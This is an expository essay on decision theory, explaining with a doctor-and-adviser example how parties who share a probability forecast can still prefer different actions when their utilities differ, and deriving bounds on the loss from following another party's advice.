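# Agreement on probabilities and agreement on actions when utility functions differ

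## Forecasts, utilities and best actions

Choosing under uncertainty requires judging how probable each possible outcome is and how good or bad each action would be if that outcome occurred. Decision theory, the formal study of such choices, separates these judgements, using probabilities to represent what a party believes and utilities to represent what it wants. Two parties can therefore agree completely about the probabilities and still prefer different actions. For example, a doctor and an adviser may both put the chance that a patient is ill at 30 percent but weigh the burden of a needless treatment against the harm of a missed illness differently. The doctor may then want to treat at once while the adviser would rather wait.

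Two parties who agree on the probabilities will agree on what to do only if their utilities rank the same action first at those probabilities. Their utilities usually do so when illness is almost certain or almost ruled out, but may not at probabilities in between. When the best actions differ, how much the choice matters depends on the utilities, which are not part of the forecast.

### Expected utility

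A forecast is a probability, or a list of probabilities, for the possible outcomes. A utility function assigns a number to each pair of action and outcome, saying how good that pair is for one party. To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each pair by the probability of its outcome and add up the results:

EU(a) = Σ p(y) · u(a, y), summed over the outcomes y.

The best action is the one with the highest expected utility.

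The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example in which the forecast stays the same but the best action changes. A walker thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes an umbrella, she stays dry but encumbered in any weather, which she values at 5. If she leaves it, she gets wet if it rains (0) and walks dry and free if it does not (10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the values 5, 0 and 10 are replaced with 4, 2 and 8, she still likes walking free best and getting wet least, and the chance of rain is still 0.6, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

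She ranks the results in the same order in both versions, but the spacing between their utilities differs. Being dry but encumbered lies halfway between the worst and best results in the first version, and only a third of the way up in the second. Two parties who rank every result in the same order may therefore not want exactly the same things. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes which action is best, so two parties with very different numbers may want exactly the same things.

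### The doctor and the adviser

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a doctor who consults a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but it lacks information that the doctor can observe, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The adviser in the example below could be such a model or a colleague. The doctor is the decision-maker, the party who takes the action and whose payoff is at issue.

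The patient is ill (y = 1) with probability p and well (y = 0) otherwise. The two possible actions are treating and waiting. Treating cures any illness but carries a burden c, in side effects and expense, whether or not the patient was ill. Waiting causes no loss if the patient is well and a total loss if the patient is ill.

| Action | Utility if ill (y = 1) | Utility if well (y = 0) | Expected utility |
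|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1 − c | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |

Treating is better when 1 − c exceeds 1 − p, which is to say when p exceeds c. The doctor has c = 0.2 and the adviser has c = 0.5. The adviser need not be selfish or careless to hold the higher number. It may care about the patient just as much and think the side effects worse. At a shared forecast of 0.3 the two compare like this:

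| Party | c | Treat | Wait | Best action | Loss from the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Treat | 0.1 |
| Adviser | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Wait | 0.2 |

The last column shows the payoff loss, which is the expected utility a party gives up when someone takes an action other than that party's best one. If the doctor follows the adviser and waits, she loses 0.1. More accurate arithmetic would not recover this loss, because the doctor and the adviser already agree on the forecast.

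The adviser's loss of 0.2 and the doctor's loss of 0.1 are not enough on their own to conclude that waiting is the better compromise. If all the adviser's utilities were multiplied by ten, its loss would become 2, but its choices would stay the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if utilities only record each person's preferences, there is no clear way to compare one person's units with another's. Here both scales run from 0 (ill and untreated) to 1 (well and untreated) by convention.

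### Thresholds

In a choice between two actions, the threshold is the probability at which a party switches from one to the other. The doctor's threshold is 0.2 and the adviser's is 0.5. Medicine has long used this idea. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived formulas for the probabilities of disease at which a physician should move from withholding treatment to testing, and from testing to treating.

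For the simpler case with no further test to run, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate Pauker and Kassirer's formula. Let B be the net benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease, and H the net harm of treatment to a patient who does not. The threshold is

1 / (1 + B/H).

In the running example B = 1 − c and H = c, so the formula reduces to c. For the doctor, treating an ill patient does four times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm (0.8 against 0.2), so a 0.2 probability of illness is enough to justify treatment. For the adviser, the benefit and the harm are equal, so the probability of illness must be at least 0.5.

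Two parties who have read the same trials can still have different treatment thresholds because they weigh harms differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for the weight that a decision-maker puts on the harms of treatment relative to the harms of the disease, and their threshold rises in proportion to that weight. If the doctor's threshold is 0.2, a party who accepts the same medical facts but counts side effects two and a half times as heavily has a threshold of 0.5. A review, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, notes that the treatment threshold varies with the subjective weight that clinicians and informed patients give to risks and benefits, and that researchers have reached no consensus on how best to determine it.

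Both parties wait if their shared probability is below 0.2, and both treat if it is above 0.5. Between the two thresholds, they choose different actions despite sharing the forecast. A threshold also determines which new information can change a decision. In an example from the National Academies Press, an abnormal exercise test leaves the probability of disease at 0.98 and a normal one leaves it at 0.76. Someone whose threshold is 0.5 would treat after either result, so the test cannot change the decision.

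The formula holds only if the utilities do not already contain the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this condition fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot, because the risk of the clot then enters the calculation twice. The problem does not arise in the running example, where y stands for an illness that the patient already has or does not have when the doctor chooses.

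The best action also depends on the rule for choosing. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that a party who maximises expected utility can discard everything about its evidence except the posterior, the probability it holds after taking the evidence into account. A more cautious party might instead maximise the utility it can secure with, say, 90 percent probability. At p = 0.3, an adviser using this rule would secure 0.5 by treating and only 0 by waiting, so it would side with the doctor without changing its forecast or utilities. Here the doctor and the adviser both maximise expected utility, so once they share a forecast, only a difference in their utilities can make them disagree about what to do.

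### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives the classical conditions under which two people should share a forecast. If they have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

Two parties have the same prior, or a common prior, if they held the same probabilities before either received any private information. All their later differences must then come from what each has seen. This is a strong assumption. Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg, in *Common Priors*, concede that agents without a common prior can disagree easily. They report the defence that it would be strange for rational beliefs to depend on seemingly arbitrary features of an agent's starting point.

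A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. The fact becomes common knowledge only once a student says it aloud.

The extra levels matter for forecasts too. Imagine twenty patients, each equally likely to walk in, who fall into four groups:

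- Group A: three patients, all ill.
- Group B: seven patients, all well.
- Group C: seven patients, all well.
- Group D: three patients, all ill.

The doctor's examination distinguishes groups A and B from C and D. The adviser's test distinguishes only D from the rest. The patient belongs to group A. The doctor knows the patient is in A or B and puts the probability of illness at 3/10. The adviser has excluded only D and puts it at 3/17, about 0.18. Their forecasts differ even though each can work out the other's. The doctor knows that the adviser would give 3/17 for anyone in A or B, and the adviser knows that the doctor would give 3/10 for a patient from any group.

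This case does not contradict Aumann's theorem, because the forecasts are not common knowledge. As far as the adviser knows, the patient could be in group C, and then the doctor could not have ruled out D, where the adviser's forecast would have been 1. So the adviser does not know that the doctor knows the adviser's forecast.

Suppose the adviser now says "3/17", which excludes group D for both of them. If the patient were in group C, the doctor's forecast would drop to 0. The doctor instead says "0.3" again, so the adviser infers that the patient is in A or B and also moves to 0.3. The two forecasts are now equal and common knowledge, but at 0.3 the doctor treats and the adviser would still wait.

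Aumann's theorem allows this because its conditions involve a prior, an event and two posteriors, but not utilities. Two parties can reach the same p under the theorem, but p may still be above one party's c and below the other's. Later theorems replace probabilities with decisions, and later protocols turn exchanges like this one into general procedures.

### Calibration

Two parties can also share a forecast that is badly wrong. The usual minimum test of a forecaster against the facts is calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, 30 percent of the events given a probability of 30 percent occur in the long run. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) illustrates this with rain. If the doctor is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a forecast of 0.3 turn out to be ill.

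Suppose exactly 30 of the 100 patients are ill. If the doctor treats all 100, the doctor's utilities add up to 80. If the doctor waits with all 100, the 70 healthy patients contribute 1 each, for a total of 70. The payoff loss of 0.1 per patient therefore adds up to an actual loss of 10 over the group, whichever 30 patients are ill. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves more generally that if forecasts are calibrated on each set of cases with the same utility, the total expected utility equals the total utility the party actually receives.

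This is why people with different aims can use the same forecast. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give the examples of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, hold a party outdoors or turn off the sprinklers, all from one prediction of rain. Someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by being caught in the rain without one should carry it whenever the true probability of rain is at least 0.1. If she has only a calibrated forecast, she should apply the same rule to it. More generally, taking the best action for a calibrated forecast does at least as well as any other rule that turns forecasts into actions (*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, 2025).

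Without calibration, the guarantee no longer holds. If only 10 of the 100 patients at 0.3 were ill, waiting would have given the doctor a total utility of 90 and treating still 80, so the doctor's rule would have picked the worse action every time. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) applies the word "actionable" to measures of calibration error that put an upper limit on how much utility a decision-maker can lose from such errors.

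Calibration is still a modest standard. Dawid notes that a forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every day would meet it. The medical equivalent is an adviser who says 0.3 for everybody in a population where 30 percent are ill. A better-informed adviser might say 0.05 for half of these patients and 0.55 for the other half, and be right about the frequencies in both halves. A doctor who relies on the first adviser treats everyone and gets an average utility of 0.8. A doctor who relies on the second waits with the low-risk half, treats the high-risk half, and averages 0.875.

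The finer forecast also resolves the disagreement about what to do. At 0.05 both parties want to wait and at 0.55 both want to treat, although neither has changed its utilities. Another test might therefore resolve a disagreement about actions at 0.3, but better information can also move a patient into the range between the two thresholds, where the parties disagree.

The two advisers also show that calibration alone does not guarantee agreement on forecasts. Both are perfectly calibrated, but one gives a patient in the high-risk half a probability of 0.3 and the other gives 0.55. Gopalan and Hu make the same point with a day for which one calibrated predictor gives a 60 percent chance of rain and another gives 30 percent. Both can be calibrated because each averages over a different set of days.

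## One utility function, two nearby forecasts

Suppose the adviser bases its recommendation on the doctor's utilities instead of its own, so that both favor treatment when they put the probability of illness above 0.2. They can then favor different actions only if their forecasts differ. People who talk until they agree usually stop when their numbers are close, so the practical case is a small gap ε between the two forecasts. The doctor wants to know how much she can lose, by her own forecast, if she takes the action that is best under the adviser's.

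That depends on how fast expected utility changes with the forecast. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that any action's expected utility can change per unit of change in the forecast. When the only question is whether the patient is ill, each action's expected utility is a straight line in p, with slope equal to the utility if ill minus the utility if well. For the doctor, waiting has slope 0 − 1 = −1 and treating has slope 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The steepest slope has size 1, so L = 1.

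### The 2Lε bound

If two forecasts p and q lie within ε of each other, the best action under p loses at most 2Lε in expected utility under q, compared with the best action under q. In the proof, EU(x, p) is the expected utility of action x under forecast p, a is the best action under p, and b is the best action under q.

1. EU(a, q) ≥ EU(a, p) − Lε, because moving the forecast from p to q changes the expected utility of a by at most Lε.
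2. EU(a, p) ≥ EU(b, p), because a is best under p.
3. EU(b, p) ≥ EU(b, q) − Lε, because the same move changes the expected utility of b by at most Lε.

Combining the three lines gives EU(a, q) ≥ EU(b, q) − 2Lε. The factor of 2 is needed because the expected utility of a can be up to Lε higher under p than under q, while that of b can be up to Lε lower.

The same steps work when q is the frequency of an outcome rather than a second person's opinion. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) applies them to a slightly miscalibrated forecaster. It measures error as the average distance between the forecast and the share of cases in which the outcome occurs after that forecast. If this error is at most ε and utilities lie between 0 and 1, a party who takes the best action for each forecast loses at most 2ε in average utility compared with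 any other rule for turning those forecasts into actions.

No constant smaller than 2 would work for every utility function. Take two actions with expected utilities

u(a, p) = p and u(b, p) = 1 − p.

For example, a could be a bet that pays 1 if the patient is ill, and b a bet that pays 1 if the patient is well. The slopes are 1 and −1, so L = 1. At a forecast of 0.499, the best action is b. At a forecast 0.02 higher, 0.519, a is worth 0.519 and b is worth 0.481, so choosing b loses 0.038, just under the bound of 0.04. More generally, if the lower forecast is 0.5 − δ, with 0 < δ < ε, and the higher forecast is ε above it, choosing b at the higher forecast loses 2(ε − δ), which approaches 2ε as δ shrinks to 0.

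The doctor can lose at most ε. Her line for treating is flat, so the difference in expected utility between her two actions changes by only 1 per unit of forecast. The bound gives 2ε because she calculated L without first shifting her utilities to make it as small as possible. Adding the same amount to the utility of every action in the event of illness cannot change which action is best. If she adds 0.5 to both before applying the bound, the slopes become 0.5 for treating and −0.5 for waiting, L falls to 0.5, and the bound falls to ε.

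### Naming the same action, or finding the other's nearly as good

Two parties can recommend different actions even when following the other's recommendation would reduce the expected payoff only slightly. If the adviser's forecast is 0.19 and the doctor's is 0.21, the adviser recommends waiting and the doctor prefers to treat. Under the doctor's forecast, the expected payoff is 0.80 for treating and 0.79 for waiting, so following the adviser would lower her expected payoff by 0.01. Forecasts that are far apart can also lead to the same action, as 0.25 and 0.95 both lead to treating.

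| Adviser's forecast | Doctor's forecast | Best actions | Adviser's view of the loss from the doctor's action | Doctor's view of the loss from the adviser's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.21 | Wait, treat | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | Treat, treat | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | Wait, treat | 0.15 | 0.75 |

"Agreement on an action" can therefore mean that both parties name the same action, or that each finds the other's action nearly as good as its own. Collina and colleagues use the looser meaning in their 2024 paper on agreement protocols. Two parties agree if, under each party's own forecast, the expected utility of the other's recommended action is within a set tolerance of the best available. A party can check its half of this condition knowing only its own forecast and the other's recommendation. By the 2Lε bound, a forecast gap of ε guarantees agreement in this looser sense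 with a tolerance of 2Lε.

The looser meaning is often more useful. Suppose the doctor can choose any dose a between 0 and 1, and her utility is 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. Her best dose equals her forecast, so two parties with forecasts of 0.19 and 0.21 choose different doses. But each expects to lose only 0.0004, the square of the difference between their forecasts, by using the other's dose. The 2Lε bound, with L again equal to 1, allows a loss of 0.04. When actions can be finely adjusted, a small difference in forecast changes the best action only slightly, and the loss is far below the bound. The loss can come close to the bound when there are only a few options and a small difference in forecast changes which one is best.

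Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so an action that is best under two forecasts is also best under every forecast between them. Parties who both treat at 0.25 and 0.95 could therefore settle on any intermediate number and still treat. But their agreement on treating is little evidence that they would agree if the options changed. Suppose a half dose becomes available, with utility 0.9 if the patient is well and 0.6 if the patient is ill. At 0.25 the half dose has an expected utility of 0.825 and beats full treatment at 0.8. At 0.95 its expected utility is only 0.615, so the parties now recommend different actions, and the one at 0.95 would lose 0.185 in expected utility by taking the other's advice.

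### When nearby forecasts must name the same action

However small ε is, as long as it is above zero, it cannot by itself guarantee that both parties name the same action, because the two forecasts may lie on either side of the threshold. The guarantee needs a margin. If the best action under p leads every other action by more than 2Lε, it is also the best action under every forecast within ε of p. The proof again moves each action by at most Lε. The leading action a falls by no more than Lε and any rival b rises by no more than Lε, so a lead of more than 2Lε survives:

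EU(a, q) ≥ EU(a, p) − Lε > EU(b, p) + Lε ≥ EU(b, q).

With the adjusted utilities, where L = 0.5, the doctor's lead is the distance between her forecast and 0.2, and it must exceed ε. If her forecast is 0.25, she can be sure that anyone who uses her utilities and has a forecast within 0.02 of hers would also treat, but she can't be sure of this if her forecast is 0.21. She needs to know only her own forecast and the size of the gap, not whether the adviser's forecast is higher or lower.

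With more than two outcomes, the threshold becomes a boundary between regions. *Learning Convex Partitions and Computing Game-theoretic Equilibria from Best Response Queries* (2018) divides the set of all forecasts into convex regions, one for each action, and defines the γ-interior of a region as the points that stay inside it after any move of up to γ that gives a valid forecast. Two parties name the same action if one party's forecast is in the ε-interior of a region and the other's is within ε of that forecast. For the doctor, with γ = 0.02, the interior of the "treat" region runs from 0.22 to 1. There is no margin at the top because no forecast can be higher than 1.

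The condition also shows why the share of split recommendations depends on the patients. If forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 4 percent of them fall within 0.02 of the doctor's threshold. In a clinic that sees mainly borderline cases, nearly all of them might. The loss per patient stays at or below 0.02 in either case, but the clinic with borderline cases would see far more split recommendations.

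A party can remove the sudden switch by choosing at random, picking each action with a probability proportional to exp(k · EU), where a larger k means a stronger preference for the better action. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that the probability of picking any given action then changes by at most 2kL per unit of change in the forecast. With k = 20, the doctor would treat 45 percent of patients at 0.19 and 55 percent at 0.21, instead of none and all. The drawback is that she sometimes deliberately takes the worse action, a policy few doctors would want to explain to a patient. At 0.25 she would still leave 27 percent of patients untreated, which lowers expected utility by about 0.013 on average.

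### Stakes

L has the same units as the utility function, so multiplying every utility by 1,000 also multiplies L, the bound and the loss by 1,000. Research on forecasts for decisions usually avoids this by scaling utilities to between 0 and 1. Gopalan and Hu describe Calibration Decision Loss, the largest payoff loss that a miscalibrated forecast can cause over all decision tasks with payoffs in that range. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) uses the same range and matches each task with a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring forecasts that gives an honest report the highest expected score.

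A measure that covers all tasks needs a limit on the size of payoffs. Otherwise, multiplying the payoffs of a task with a small loss could make the worst case as bad as you like. Scaling payoffs to fit the limit is harmless for comparing two forecasters, but it can hide how much is at stake, which may matter most to someone making a single decision.

Suppose a doctor loses 1,000 by missing a rare illness, 5 by treating a patient whether or not the patient is ill, and nothing by waiting if the patient is well. If p is the probability of illness, treatment is worthwhile when 1,000p exceeds 5, so the threshold is 0.005. The adviser puts the probability at 0.002 and the doctor puts it at 0.012, a gap of only 0.01. The adviser recommends waiting, with an expected loss of 2 by its forecast. By the doctor's forecast, waiting has an expected loss of 12, so following the advice would increase her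 expected loss by 7, which is more than the entire loss from treatment.

Here L = 1,000 and the bound is 2 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 20. This is useless to the doctor, because she could ignore all forecasts, treat everyone, and never lose more than 5, the loss from an unnecessary treatment. Adjusting the utilities as before halves the bound to 10, which is still twice the most she could lose by treating everyone. The bound can't be lowered further, because the loss approaches 10 when the adviser's forecast is just below 0.005 and the doctor's is just below 0.015.

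On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss of 7 becomes 0.007, the bound of 20 becomes 0.02, and the cost of treatment becomes 0.005. The loss and the bound still exceed the cost of treatment, though both look negligible on this scale. To keep the possible loss to a tenth of the treatment cost, the parties' forecasts would have to be within 0.0005 of each other. A gap of one percentage point is large for a rare disaster, and here it makes the doctor's forecast of 0.012 six times the adviser's 0.002.

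### Unbounded and non-linear utilities

With finitely many actions and outcomes, some finite L always exists, though it may be enormous. With infinitely many, it may not exist. Suppose the possible losses are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, without limit. Moving a probability of one in a million onto the outcome with a loss of a trillion lowers expected utility by about a million, and moving it further along the list lowers it by more. Two forecasts can therefore be arbitrarily close and still imply values for an action that differ by any amount. An unlimited choice of actions has the same effect. A party who may bet any sum at even odds has no largest slope. If its forecast is 0.51 and its adviser's is 0.49, each expects the other's preferred bet to lose an amount proportional to the stake, which has no upper limit.

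Some parties do not maximise expected utility. Höltgen contrasts total utility, which weights each level of utility by how often it occurs, with the minimum, which depends only on the events with the lowest utility. A doctor who judged actions by their worst possible result would value waiting at 1 if illness were impossible and at 0 if its probability were one in a billion, a drop that no finite L describes.

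The less extreme rule of maximising the utility secured with 90 percent probability has the same defect. At a forecast of 0.099, waiting secures 1 and treating secures 0.8, so a party using this rule waits. At 0.101, waiting secures only 0, so the party treats. If an adviser at 0.099 and a doctor at 0.101 both followed this rule, their forecasts would differ by 0.002, and the doctor would count the advice to wait as a loss of 0.8.

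The bound does not need linearity, because the three steps of the proof use only the limit L and the fact that each party picks the action it values most. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) applies the limit twice in the same way, without using linearity, to show that a player's best reply to one point is nearly best at every nearby point. A jump in how an action's value changes with the forecast would break the guarantee, but a doctor who subtracted a penalty for the variance of her utility would still have a finite L, because variance changes smoothly with the forecast. She would have to recalculate L, though, since it would no longer be the steepest slope of a straight line.

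### Measuring the gap with many outcomes

When the patient may have any of several illnesses, a forecast is a list of probabilities, and the distance between two lists depends on the norm. The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences, while the maximum norm takes only the largest. The L1 distance between (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.27, 0.27, 0.23, 0.23) is 0.08, and the maximum-norm distance is 0.02. The 2Lε bound holds for either norm, provided that L and ε are both defined using the same one.

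Collina and colleagues state their assumption about utilities in the L1 norm. For a party who maximises expected utility over a list of outcomes, they set L to the largest difference in any one action's utility between two outcomes. This L works for any number of outcomes, but half of it is enough. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever one forecast adds to some outcomes it must take from others, and the L1 distance counts both changes. With utilities between 0 and 1, the payoff loss is never more than the L1 distance.

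With four or more outcomes, the same L does not work for the maximum norm. If the uniform forecast shifts by (+ε, +ε, −ε, −ε), an action with utilities (1, 1, 0, 0) gains 2ε in expected utility, although no probability has moved by more than ε and no two utilities differ by more than 1. The constant for this action is therefore 2. The same L does work with two or three outcomes, because either the rises or the falls must come from a single outcome, whose probability can move by at most ε. With d outcomes and utilities between 0 and 1, the constant can be as large as d/2, rounded down when d is odd. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* accounts for this by making L a limit on the sum of the absolute slopes over all the coordinates of the forecast. For the utilities (1, 1, 0, 0), that sum is 2, which matches the constant above.

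With a hundred outcomes, two forecasts can be close in the maximum norm and still disagree greatly about the value of an action. Suppose the adviser gives each outcome a probability of 0.01, while the doctor gives the first fifty 0.02 each and rules out the rest. No probability differs by more than 0.01. One action has utility 1 if any of the first fifty outcomes occurs, another has utility 1 if any of the last fifty does, and each has utility 0 otherwise. The adviser is indifferent and might well recommend the second. The doctor is certain that the first would give utility 1 and the second 0, so by her forecast, following that recommendation would lead to the largest possible loss.

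The choice of norm matters for agreement protocols because Collina and colleagues use the maximum norm to test whether lists of forecasts agree, but use L1 in their condition on utilities. If two parties stop talking once their probabilities for each outcome are within ε of each other, the L1 gap may approach dε, where d is the number of outcomes. To get the same guarantee about payoffs as with two outcomes, they would have to divide ε by a factor roughly proportional to d, and so talk for longer. They don't need this conversion if they exchange recommended actions and apply the looser test of agreement, because that test already measures the gap in the doctor's utility.

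## One forecast, two utility functions

When the doctor and the adviser share a utility function, the most she can lose by following its advice falls to zero as their forecasts converge. If their utility functions differ, she can still lose by following its advice even when their forecasts are identical. How much she loses depends on the shared forecast and on how the two utility functions differ.

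### The disagreement interval

The doctor's threshold for treating is 0.2 and the adviser's is 0.5. Given the same forecast p, they disagree exactly when p is between 0.2 and 0.5, where the doctor would treat and the adviser would wait.

If she gives way and waits, she loses p − 0.2, which rises from almost nothing just above 0.2 to almost 0.3 just below 0.5. If she treats anyway, the adviser loses 0.5 − p on its own utility scale, and this loss shrinks as p rises. The disagreement therefore hardly matters to her when p is 0.22, or to the adviser when p is 0.48.

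The two thresholds determine the interval but not how many patients fall inside it. The table shows four clinics with the same doctor and the same adviser.

| Shared forecasts in the clinic | Patients they disagree about | Doctor's average loss per patient if she follows the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 30% | 0.045 |
| 0.02 for 95% of patients, 0.6 for the rest | 0% | 0 |
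| Spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 | 75% | 0.1125 |
| 0.21 for every patient | 100% | 0.01 |

The second clinic might be a screening programme, and the third a specialist who sees the patients other doctors were unsure about. If we find that the two parties never disagree in the screening programme, we have learned very little about how often they would disagree about the specialist's patients. Counting disagreements without looking at their size can also mislead. In the last row, the parties disagree about every patient, yet the doctor loses less than a quarter as much by following the adviser as she does in the first clinic.

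### Differences that never change a choice

Some differences between utility functions leave the interval empty. Suppose the adviser's utility for each pair of action and outcome is k times the doctor's, with k positive, plus an amount s(y) that depends only on the outcome. Then

EU_adviser(a) = k · EU_doctor(a) + Σ p(y) · s(y).

The last term is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which action is best. Suppose an adviser finds illness more distressing than the doctor does, and subtracts 0.4 from both utilities when the patient is ill. Its threshold is still 0.2, the same as the doctor's, so they prefer the same action given the same forecast.

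This result also appears in game theory, with an opponent's move in place of the outcome. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) gives the example of a player whose payoffs are in dollars. Multiplying all her payoffs by 5, or adding 10 dollars to every result in which her opponent plays his third strategy, does not change her best strategies.

Adding an amount that depends on the action can change the threshold. The adviser in the running example has the same utilities as the doctor, except that it subtracts 0.3 from the value of treating, which raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5.

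Adding a constant to an agent's utility can change its choice only if the constant applies to some actions and not others. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it shut is worth 0. Alice expects 2 from opening it, so she does. Bob's utility is Alice's plus an unknown constant, which may be −3. In the paper's calculation, the −3 applies only to opening, so with the same forecast Bob values opening at −1 and leaves the box shut. If the −3 applied to both actions, he would open it too.

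Changing the utilities while keeping their order can also change which action is best, as the umbrella example showed. Tewolde proves a general result about rules that change each utility independently of the others. If such a rule keeps the best actions the same for every utility function it might be applied to, it can only multiply the utilities by a positive number and add an amount that depends on the outcome (in a game, on the opponents' moves).

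### When two parties agree at every forecast

Tewolde's theorem is about rules that must work for any utility function. For two particular parties choosing between two actions, the condition for complete agreement is nearly the same, and the proof is short.

Let d(y) be the doctor's utility for treating minus her utility for waiting at outcome y, and let e(y) be the same difference for the adviser. Each prefers treating when the expected value of their difference under the forecast is positive. Suppose both have the same best actions at every forecast, including ties, and each action is strictly better than the other at some outcome. Then, for some positive constant k, e(y) = k · d(y) at every outcome.

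1. When a forecast makes one outcome certain, each party looks only at that outcome. So e(y) is positive where d(y) is positive, negative where it is negative, and zero where it is zero.
2. Take an outcome g at which treating is better and an outcome h at which waiting is better. Some forecast divided between g and h leaves the doctor indifferent, with p(g) · d(g) + p(h) · d(h) = 0.
3. The adviser must be indifferent at the same forecast, so p(g) · e(g) + p(h) · e(h) = 0. The two equations together give e(g)/d(g) = e(h)/d(h).
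4. The same holds for every other choice of g and h, so all the ratios equal one number k.

For the doctor, d is 0.8 if the patient is ill and −0.2 if the patient is well. For the adviser, e is 0.5 and −0.5. The ratios e/d are 0.625 and 2.5. Because these are unequal, the doctor and the adviser must disagree about the action at some probabilities of illness. With only two outcomes, the differences are proportional exactly when the thresholds are equal.

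In *Best Response Equivalence*, Morris and Ui (2003) use Farkas' lemma, a result about systems of linear inequalities, to prove a version for games. They also show that differences are proportional, with one k for all pairs of actions, exactly when one utility function is a positive multiple of the other plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. So with two actions, complete agreement allows only the harmless changes described above.

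The exception is a choice in which one action is best at every outcome. Suppose the doctor rates a cheap and safe pill as better than nothing by 0.5 if the patient is ill and by 0.1 if the patient is well, while the adviser rates it as better by 0.2 and 0.3. The ratios of the adviser's values to the doctor's are 0.4 and 3, but both would give the pill at any forecast. Their choice would never reveal that they value the pill for different reasons.

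With more than two actions, the condition applies only to pairs of actions that tie for best at some forecast. Leaving aside coincidental ties, two parties have the same best actions everywhere if and only if

- the same actions are best somewhere for both,
- the same pairs of them tie for best at some forecast, and
- for each such pair, the differences in utility are proportional.

The number k may vary from pair to pair, so the utility functions can differ in substance. Morris and Ui give an example with three actions that can be put in medical terms. A patient has infection 1, no infection, or infection 2. Drug A helps against infection 1, drug B helps against infection 2, and waiting has utility 0 in all three cases.

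| Action | Infection 1 | No infection | Infection 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | x | −x | −2x |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug B | −2y | −y | y |

The best action at each forecast is the same for all positive x and y. Changing x changes how much is at stake in giving drug A, but it doesn't change which forecasts make drug A better than waiting. At those forecasts, drug A is also better than drug B. So a doctor with x = y = 1 and an adviser with x = 3 and y = 1 always choose the same action given the same forecast.

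At probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the doctor and the adviser agree on what to do only because waiting is an option and both would choose it. If they had to choose a drug, the doctor would choose A, valuing it at −0.5 and B at −0.8, while the adviser would choose B, valuing it at −0.8 and A at −1.5.

The parties can be sure of agreeing whichever actions remain available only if they rank every pair of actions the same way at every forecast. Morris and Ui show that, if no action is worse than another at every outcome, the same k must again apply to all pairs. In *A Derivation of Expected Utility Maximization in the Context of a Game*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001) derive an "almost-unique" table of utilities from a party's ranking of its actions at every forecast, under conditions on those rankings.

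Herrmann and colleagues reach a similarly strict conclusion about delegation. If a person would delegate every decision in a sufficiently rich set to an agent, the agent must share any strict preference between acts that she would have after learning the agent's beliefs and utilities. They add that she can tolerate more misalignment if she delegates only certain kinds of decision. A doctor who consults an adviser about one treatment is in that position.

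### The utility gap and the combined bound

Most pairs of utility functions are neither equivalent nor opposed, so the doctor needs a measure of how far apart they are. The measure should ignore the differences that never change a choice. Let u be the doctor's utility function and v the adviser's. The utility gap η is the smallest value that the largest difference

|u(a, y) − k · v(a, y) − s(y)|

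can be brought down to by choosing a positive k and an amount s(y) for each outcome. Only the adviser's numbers move, which keeps η in the doctor's units.

Now suppose the forecasts also differ, with the adviser's forecast p within ε of the doctor's forecast q. The adviser's utilities after the adjustment are v, the adviser's best action is a, and the doctor's best action is b.

1. EU_u(a, q) ≥ EU_u(a, p) − Lε, because the forecast moves by at most ε.
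2. EU_u(a, p) ≥ EU_v(a, p) − η, because no utility differs by more than η.
3. EU_v(a, p) ≥ EU_v(b, p), because a is the adviser's best action.
4. EU_v(b, p) ≥ EU_u(b, p) − η, for the same reason as in step 2.
5. EU_u(b, p) ≥ EU_u(b, q) − Lε, for the same reason as in step 1.

Together these give EU_u(a, q) ≥ EU_u(b, q) − 2η − 2Lε. By taking the adviser's best action, the doctor loses at most

2η + 2Lε.

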